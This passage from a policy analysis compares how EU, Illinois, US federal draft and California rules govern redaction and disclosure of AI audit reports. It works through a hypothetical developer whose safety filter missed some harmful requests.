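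The notice leaves out the 48 requests that got through, although the tutoring company might want to use them to test a second filter. If that filter caught 80% of what the first one missed, the overall miss rate would fall from 12% to 2.4%. The auditor could run the 48 requests through the company's filter and return only the score, so the company would learn how well its filter worked without holding a list of ways to get past the developer's filter.

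### Should the notice be public?

The case for a separate tier is strongest before the developer repairs the filter. The tutoring company needs to know that the weakness concerns self-harm to protect its pupils, but publishing the category might help people get harmful answers. A private notice also lets the developer write more plainly about a customer's use than it would in a statement for everyone.

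But a secret shared with thousands of firms probably won't stay secret. Suppose 5,000 firms receive the notice and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is more than 99%. With 20 firms, it is about 2%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the number of recipients can matter more than how careful each one is. An attacker might also get the notice without a leak by posing as a future customer, because Article 53(1)(b) covers companies that only intend to build on a model.

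The harm from a leak would depend on what the notice contains. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* warns that a student who knew how a cheating detector worked might evade it, and that a competitor could copy a pricing model and benefit from the business knowledge behind it. The notice for the school tutor would not explain how the filter works or how the developer trained the model.

Secrecy also causes problems for deployers. A school that had promised confidentiality could switch off its AI tutor but might not be able to tell parents why. A business comparing models would want the audit information before becoming a customer, and a small business may not have a lawyer to review a confidentiality agreement.

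EU law already treats much of what deployers need as suitable for publication. Annex VIII of the AI Act, in an extract from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to submit their instructions for use to an EU database, except for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Under a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the relevant section of the database should be free and open to the public. The test results in those instructions will therefore be available to parents at a school as well as to the school itself. The code of practice also encourages developers to consider publishing their model documentation, although it otherwise expects recipients to keep it confidential.

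Deployers therefore need a document written for their decisions, but most of it does not have to be secret. The developer could publish everything in the notice except the category, and tell the category privately to customers whose products allow open conversation with children or distressed people. It could add the category to the public notice once the auditor confirms the repair. It could disclose the unfinished tests publicly from the start, since knowing about them helps every customer.

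A confidential version is easier to justify when an evaluator has examined one deployer's system. The report on the school tutor might include pupils' conversations and the tutoring company's incident records, which other customers don't need to see. Only a few organisations would receive it, so a leak would be less likely and easier to trace.

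## Who decides what moves from one tier to another?

The developer with the leaky filter could publish the weak category once an auditor confirms the repair. But under most current rules, the developer both decides whether hiding the category was justified and releases it afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the companies building the most advanced models largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. They can do this because they hold the information evaluators need.

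### Four sets of rules compared

The table covers the public version under each set of rules. For embedded assessments, it uses the terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend, because actual contracts vary.

| | Digital Services Act | EU code of practice | Illinois Act | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first cut? | The company | The company, which also writes the summary | The developer | The developer, from a report the evaluator wrote |
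| On what grounds? | Confidentiality, security of the service, public security, harm to users | Keeping safeguards effective, sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Sensitive information, narrowly defined in advance |
| Who sees the reasons? | The Commission and the national coordinator | Nobody has to | Everyone, as far as secrecy allows | The evaluator, who tells readers whether the cuts are material |
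| Who can overrule the cut? | The Commission, by enforcing the Act after publication | Nobody expressly | Nobody expressly, though the Attorney General can sue | The evaluator, if the finding is merely unfavourable |
| What if the cut was wrong? | Possible infringement and fine | No stated consequence | Possible penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | The evaluator can say so, and the contract settles the rest |

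The Digital Services Act is the strongest of the four on paper, because the Commission has the text hidden from the public, the company's reasons for hiding it, and the power to impose a fine. In Illinois, nobody outside the developer is guaranteed to have all three.

With little added burden, the EU could make companies publish a short reason beside each redaction, as Illinois does, and Illinois could give its officials the full text, as the EU does.

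Embedded assessments lack a procedure for cases where the evaluator and developer disagree about whether a passage is sensitive at all. Charnock and colleagues would send serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. That route is meant for safety problems, but an evaluator could use it to challenge a redaction that hides one. However, these bodies are all part of the developer's own governance. When other mechanisms fail, Charnock and colleagues would eventually involve a government body.

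### One finding under each set of rules

Suppose the report on the hypothetical developer contains these four sentences:

1. The developer released the model with 6 of 40 required safety tests unfinished.
2. The head of product approved the release and knew about the unfinished tests.
3. A filter missed 12% of harmful requests in one category.
4. The category was self-harm.

This comparison assumes that the audit covers all of this in every case, so that only disclosure differs. Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks, so the category there would have to be something like biological weapons. Under the EU code, the sentences would appear in the developer's own Model Report instead of an audit report.

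In the table, "others" means deployers and the public, and italics mark a choice that somebody has to make.

| Sentence | Digital Services Act | EU code of practice | Illinois Act | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfinished tests | Regulator. Others too, unless *the company calls it confidential* | Regulator, if *the developer reports its own breach*. *Developer decides* for others | Everyone, if *the auditor considers it material* | Everyone, unless *the developer redacts it and the evaluator accepts the reason* |
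| 2. Who approved the release | Regulator. *Company decides* for others | Regulator, if *the developer reports it*. *Developer decides* for others | Everyone, if *the auditor includes it* | *Evaluator decides* whether to include it |
| 3. The 12% miss rate | Regulator. *Company decides* for others | Regulator. *Developer decides* for others | *Developer decides* for everyone | Everyone, unless *the developer redacts it as sensitive* |
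| 4. The category | Regulator. *Company decides* for others | Regulator. *Developer decides* for others | *Developer decides* for everyone | *Developer may redact it*, and the evaluator says whether the gap matters |

The sentence about unfinished tests should be the easiest to publish, since it helps no attacker. Yet it could be left out under any of these rules. A company might claim that it is confidential, a developer might never report it, or an auditor might decide that six tests out of 40 are not a material deviation. A rule that developers may never redact a breach of their own safety requirements would deal with the first problem. Solving the other two requires an auditor who looks for breaches and must list them.

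The category of weapon that the filter failed to cover is a real secret until the developer repairs the filter. The rules differ mainly in who besides the developer would know it. Under the Digital Services Act, two authorities would, and under the code, the AI Office would. In Illinois, only the auditor is sure to know it, and the auditor may have promised not to disclose it.

Of these four rules, only the EU code entitles a deployer, such as a company building a school tutor, to ask about the model's limitations. Under the other three, the deployer has to wait for the public version, and nobody has to consider whether it needs the information before everyone else.

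### What can bring hidden text out later

A good reason for redacting something may last only a few weeks. But neither the Digital Services Act nor the Illinois Act requires companies to restore the text once that reason no longer applies. The Illinois Act does require developers to keep the redacted information for five years.

Other events can still move information between tiers.

| Event | Digital Services Act | EU code of practice | Illinois Act | Embedded assessment |
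|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deadline | Public version within three months of the audit report | Regular updates for the AI Office, with no deadline for the public summary | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Public report at least every three months |
| Failure to fix a problem | Next year's audit may report it | An update may tell the AI Office | Next year's audit may report it | Next report lists recommendations not yet addressed |
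| A serious incident | No release of redacted text | New information for the AI Office | Separate report to the state, normally within 72 hours | Targeted investigation |
| A records request | Possible, but the Commission refused one for X's risk assessment | Possible in principle, but the duty of confidentiality is a strong reason to refuse | Not for unredacted reports | Only if a public body holds a copy |
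| A regulator's own publication | The Commission can publicise its investigations | Limited by the duty of confidentiality | Yearly incident figures for lawmakers from 2029 | No regulator has a set role |

Deadlines are the most reliable of these events because nobody has to decide that the time is right, but they can delay disclosure. A platform covered by the Digital Services Act must do a risk assessment before launching a function that is likely to affect the platform's risks. The European Commission says the platform must send this assessment to the authorities as soon as it is complete, but that the platform publishes it only with its yearly reports. The public therefore might not read about the risks of a new chatbot feature until more than a year after the feature appears.

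None of the four has an equivalent of the rule for US audit firms, under which criticisms that a firm fails to address become public after at least 12 months. The closest is Charnock and colleagues' proposal that each public report list the recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. This would put pressure on slow developers without publishing the details of unfixed weaknesses.

Suppose someone in Illinois exploited the leaky filter to make a biological weapon that killed more than 50 people. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, once the developer had good grounds to believe this had happened, it would have 72 hours to report it to the Agency and the Attorney General. The incident report must give the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. These rules would not make the developer restore the sentences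 about the filter in the audit report, even in the state's copy.

Officials could pass the incident report to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after giving strong consideration to trade secrets and security. The public could not get it through a records request. From January 2029, the Agency must send lawmakers and the Governor a yearly report on incidents, with figures anonymised and combined. The Act does not require that report to include anything about audits.

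A court could order the disclosure of any of these documents in a lawsuit, but whether it does depends on general law, not on the disclosure rules. The court may also restrict who sees the evidence, so the report might go only to the other side's lawyers. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how to handle legally compelled disclosure, which would at least prevent an argument about it during a lawsuit.

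### Taking the decision away from the developer

A body with the power to make binding decisions could settle what moves between tiers. Brundage and colleagues suggested arbitration for disputes over redactions, which determine what everyone other than the auditor may read. Kalkar and colleagues' scheme includes an arbitrator for disputes over what the auditor may see. These access disputes matter more, because without access the auditor may never make the findings that would be published.

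In a redaction dispute, the arbitrator could read the disputed passage, the developer's reasons and the auditor's reply, then make a binding decision. The hypothetical case would be fairly quick, since the arbitrator would need to read only four sentences and some technical background. The arbitrator could order the developer to publish the first three sentences immediately and the fourth after the repair.

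A suitable arbitrator would be hard to find, because he or she would have to understand AI security, have no ties to the developer or its rivals, and be trusted with secrets that the developer did not want to show anyone. If the assessment is voluntary, a developer that loses a dispute can also decline to take part next time. Arbitration would therefore work best where the law already requires an audit.

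A simpler option is to let the auditor publish a note of disagreement. METR did something similar when it corrected two of Anthropic's reasons for redactions in a sabotage report, and Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators say whether any redaction is material. The auditor might write, "The developer removed one sentence on grounds of public safety. We believe it could have been published." Readers would then know where to direct their questions.

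The Illinois Act makes it hard for the auditor to comment on redactions, because the lead auditor signs the report before the developer redacts it. The auditor would need to see the public copy before its release and have a right to add a page. The Act provides for neither, and it allows the developer to impose confidentiality requirements that might prevent the auditor from commenting at all.

Even with that right, an auditor who hopes to be hired again may prefer not to use it. A note also leaves the text hidden, so if the developer and the auditor publicly disagree about a passage, most readers can't tell who is right.

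Officials could instead approve the public version before it is published. They have no commercial interest in hiding bad findings, and they can compare redactions across companies. The main objection is the workload. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission would have to check up to four documents a year from each of 28 services, or up to 112 in all, many of them due at about the same time. If approval took months, the public would lose the benefit of a fixed deadline.

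Officials might also approve too many redactions, because they may be blamed for an attack if they let a dangerous detail through but will rarely be found out if they hide too much. A time limit would reduce delay but not excessive caution. It would be more practical to let the company publish on time and have officials review disputed redactions. A bill in Congress takes this approach.

### The FRONTIER Act

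The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would create two kinds of outside review. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. "Very large" developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

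The bill's audit rules copy much of the Illinois text, including the 30-day deadline, the redacted copy for officials and the right to request access to a redacted report. But another clause requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the unredacted version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. The Under Secretary would therefore get the full audit report, while the US Attorney General would be entitled only to the redacted one. This may be a drafting mistake, since the Attorney General is the official who would take the developer to court.

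Under the assessment rules, the verification organisation must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer therefore cannot redact or delay the regulator's copy. The Attorney General can also ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it.

Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy that explains the character of each redaction and the reason for it. It may redact only what is "reasonably necessary" to protect the listed interests. The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can request a review of any redaction they consider too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction is reasonably necessary, and may read the full report to do so.

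This combines the better parts of the EU and Illinois rules, since the public sees the reasons for redactions and an official who can read the hidden text decides disputes. The penalties are also higher, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so keeping an unlawful redaction in place for 30 days could cost a developer $30 million.

The procedure still has several gaps. Journalists and deployers cannot request a review, and neither can the verification organisation, which is best placed to know when one is needed. The bill sets no deadline for the developer to restore the text if it loses, so the Attorney General might have to ask a court for an order. The review covers only assessments, not the yearly audits.

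The bill also allows redaction to protect the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", such as a safety filter, which Illinois does not. The hypothetical developer could use this ground to hide the weak category, which is sensible before the repair, but it might also try to hide the 12% miss rate. In an assessment, it would have to show that hiding the rate was reasonably necessary, but the rules for yearly audits contain no such test.

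Corrections may also be slow to reach the public. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, the verification organisation must send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. The duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so the old conclusion could stay on the developer's website for months after both the developer and the regulator knew it was wrong.

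State attorneys general can opt in to receive the regular and supplemental reports, but the bill is unclear about which version they would get. One clause refers to the reports that the verification organisation sends to the Under Secretary, which are complete, and another gives the states the redacted copy. Deployers get no version of their own, and people could not obtain the assessment reports through federal records requests.

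According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in areas such as outside audits. The summary names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. If Congress passed the bill, the dispute over what Illinois officials may see would probably matter much less.

That may not happen soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees, and Kalkar and colleagues list it among proposed laws. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors may have to introduce it again.

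### The draft that came before it

In June 2026, members of Congress released a broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Under this draft, verification organisations would also have sent full reports directly to the government, in this case to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive them.

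The public would have seen much less. Nobody would have had to publish the audit report, and the draft's clause on redacting public documents covers the developer's safety framework, not the report. The Center would have published periodic summaries of combined findings, with redactions chosen by its director. Readers might have learned, for example, that three developers had left required tests unfinished, but not the developers' names. The draft contains no version of the audit report for deployers.

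It also has a confusing clause on confidentiality. Information that companies give the Center as part of its general functions could not be published without their consent or used by any government to regulate them. Those functions include running the verification scheme, so a developer might argue that the clause covers its audit report. The argument is probably wrong, because verification organisations would submit the reports under a separate section that provides for enforcement, but one more sentence could have ruled it out.

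The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the draft's audit and data-sharing requirements. The July bill kept the audits and the regulator's access to full reports, and added the public copy.

### California leaves the results to the contract

California has passed two laws on AI auditors, both signed on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. It does not require any developer to hire one.

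SB 813 does not require audit results to be given to the agency, deployers or the public, so the contract between the company and the auditor will normally determine who receives them. The company could keep a bad report to itself and advertise a good one, although an organisation risks losing its designation if it makes material misrepresentations in an audit report.

The law requires each designated organisation to report on itself yearly to the agency and the legislature. The report must summarise the organisation's standards and methods and describe any relevant changes to its governance or funding. The organisation may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions in any published version. Deployers could use these reports to choose an auditor, but not to learn about a particular model.

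CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the second law, AB 1405, as enacted. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Kalkar and colleagues say auditors must register by 2029. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405*, would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. Such a rule can protect trade secrets, but its exceptions determine whether an auditor may contradict a client that misrepresents the results.

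SB 813 may still lead companies to disclose some reports in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a company's audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. A company that relied on its audit as a defence would probably have to show the plaintiff the report, including the parts it would rather withhold.
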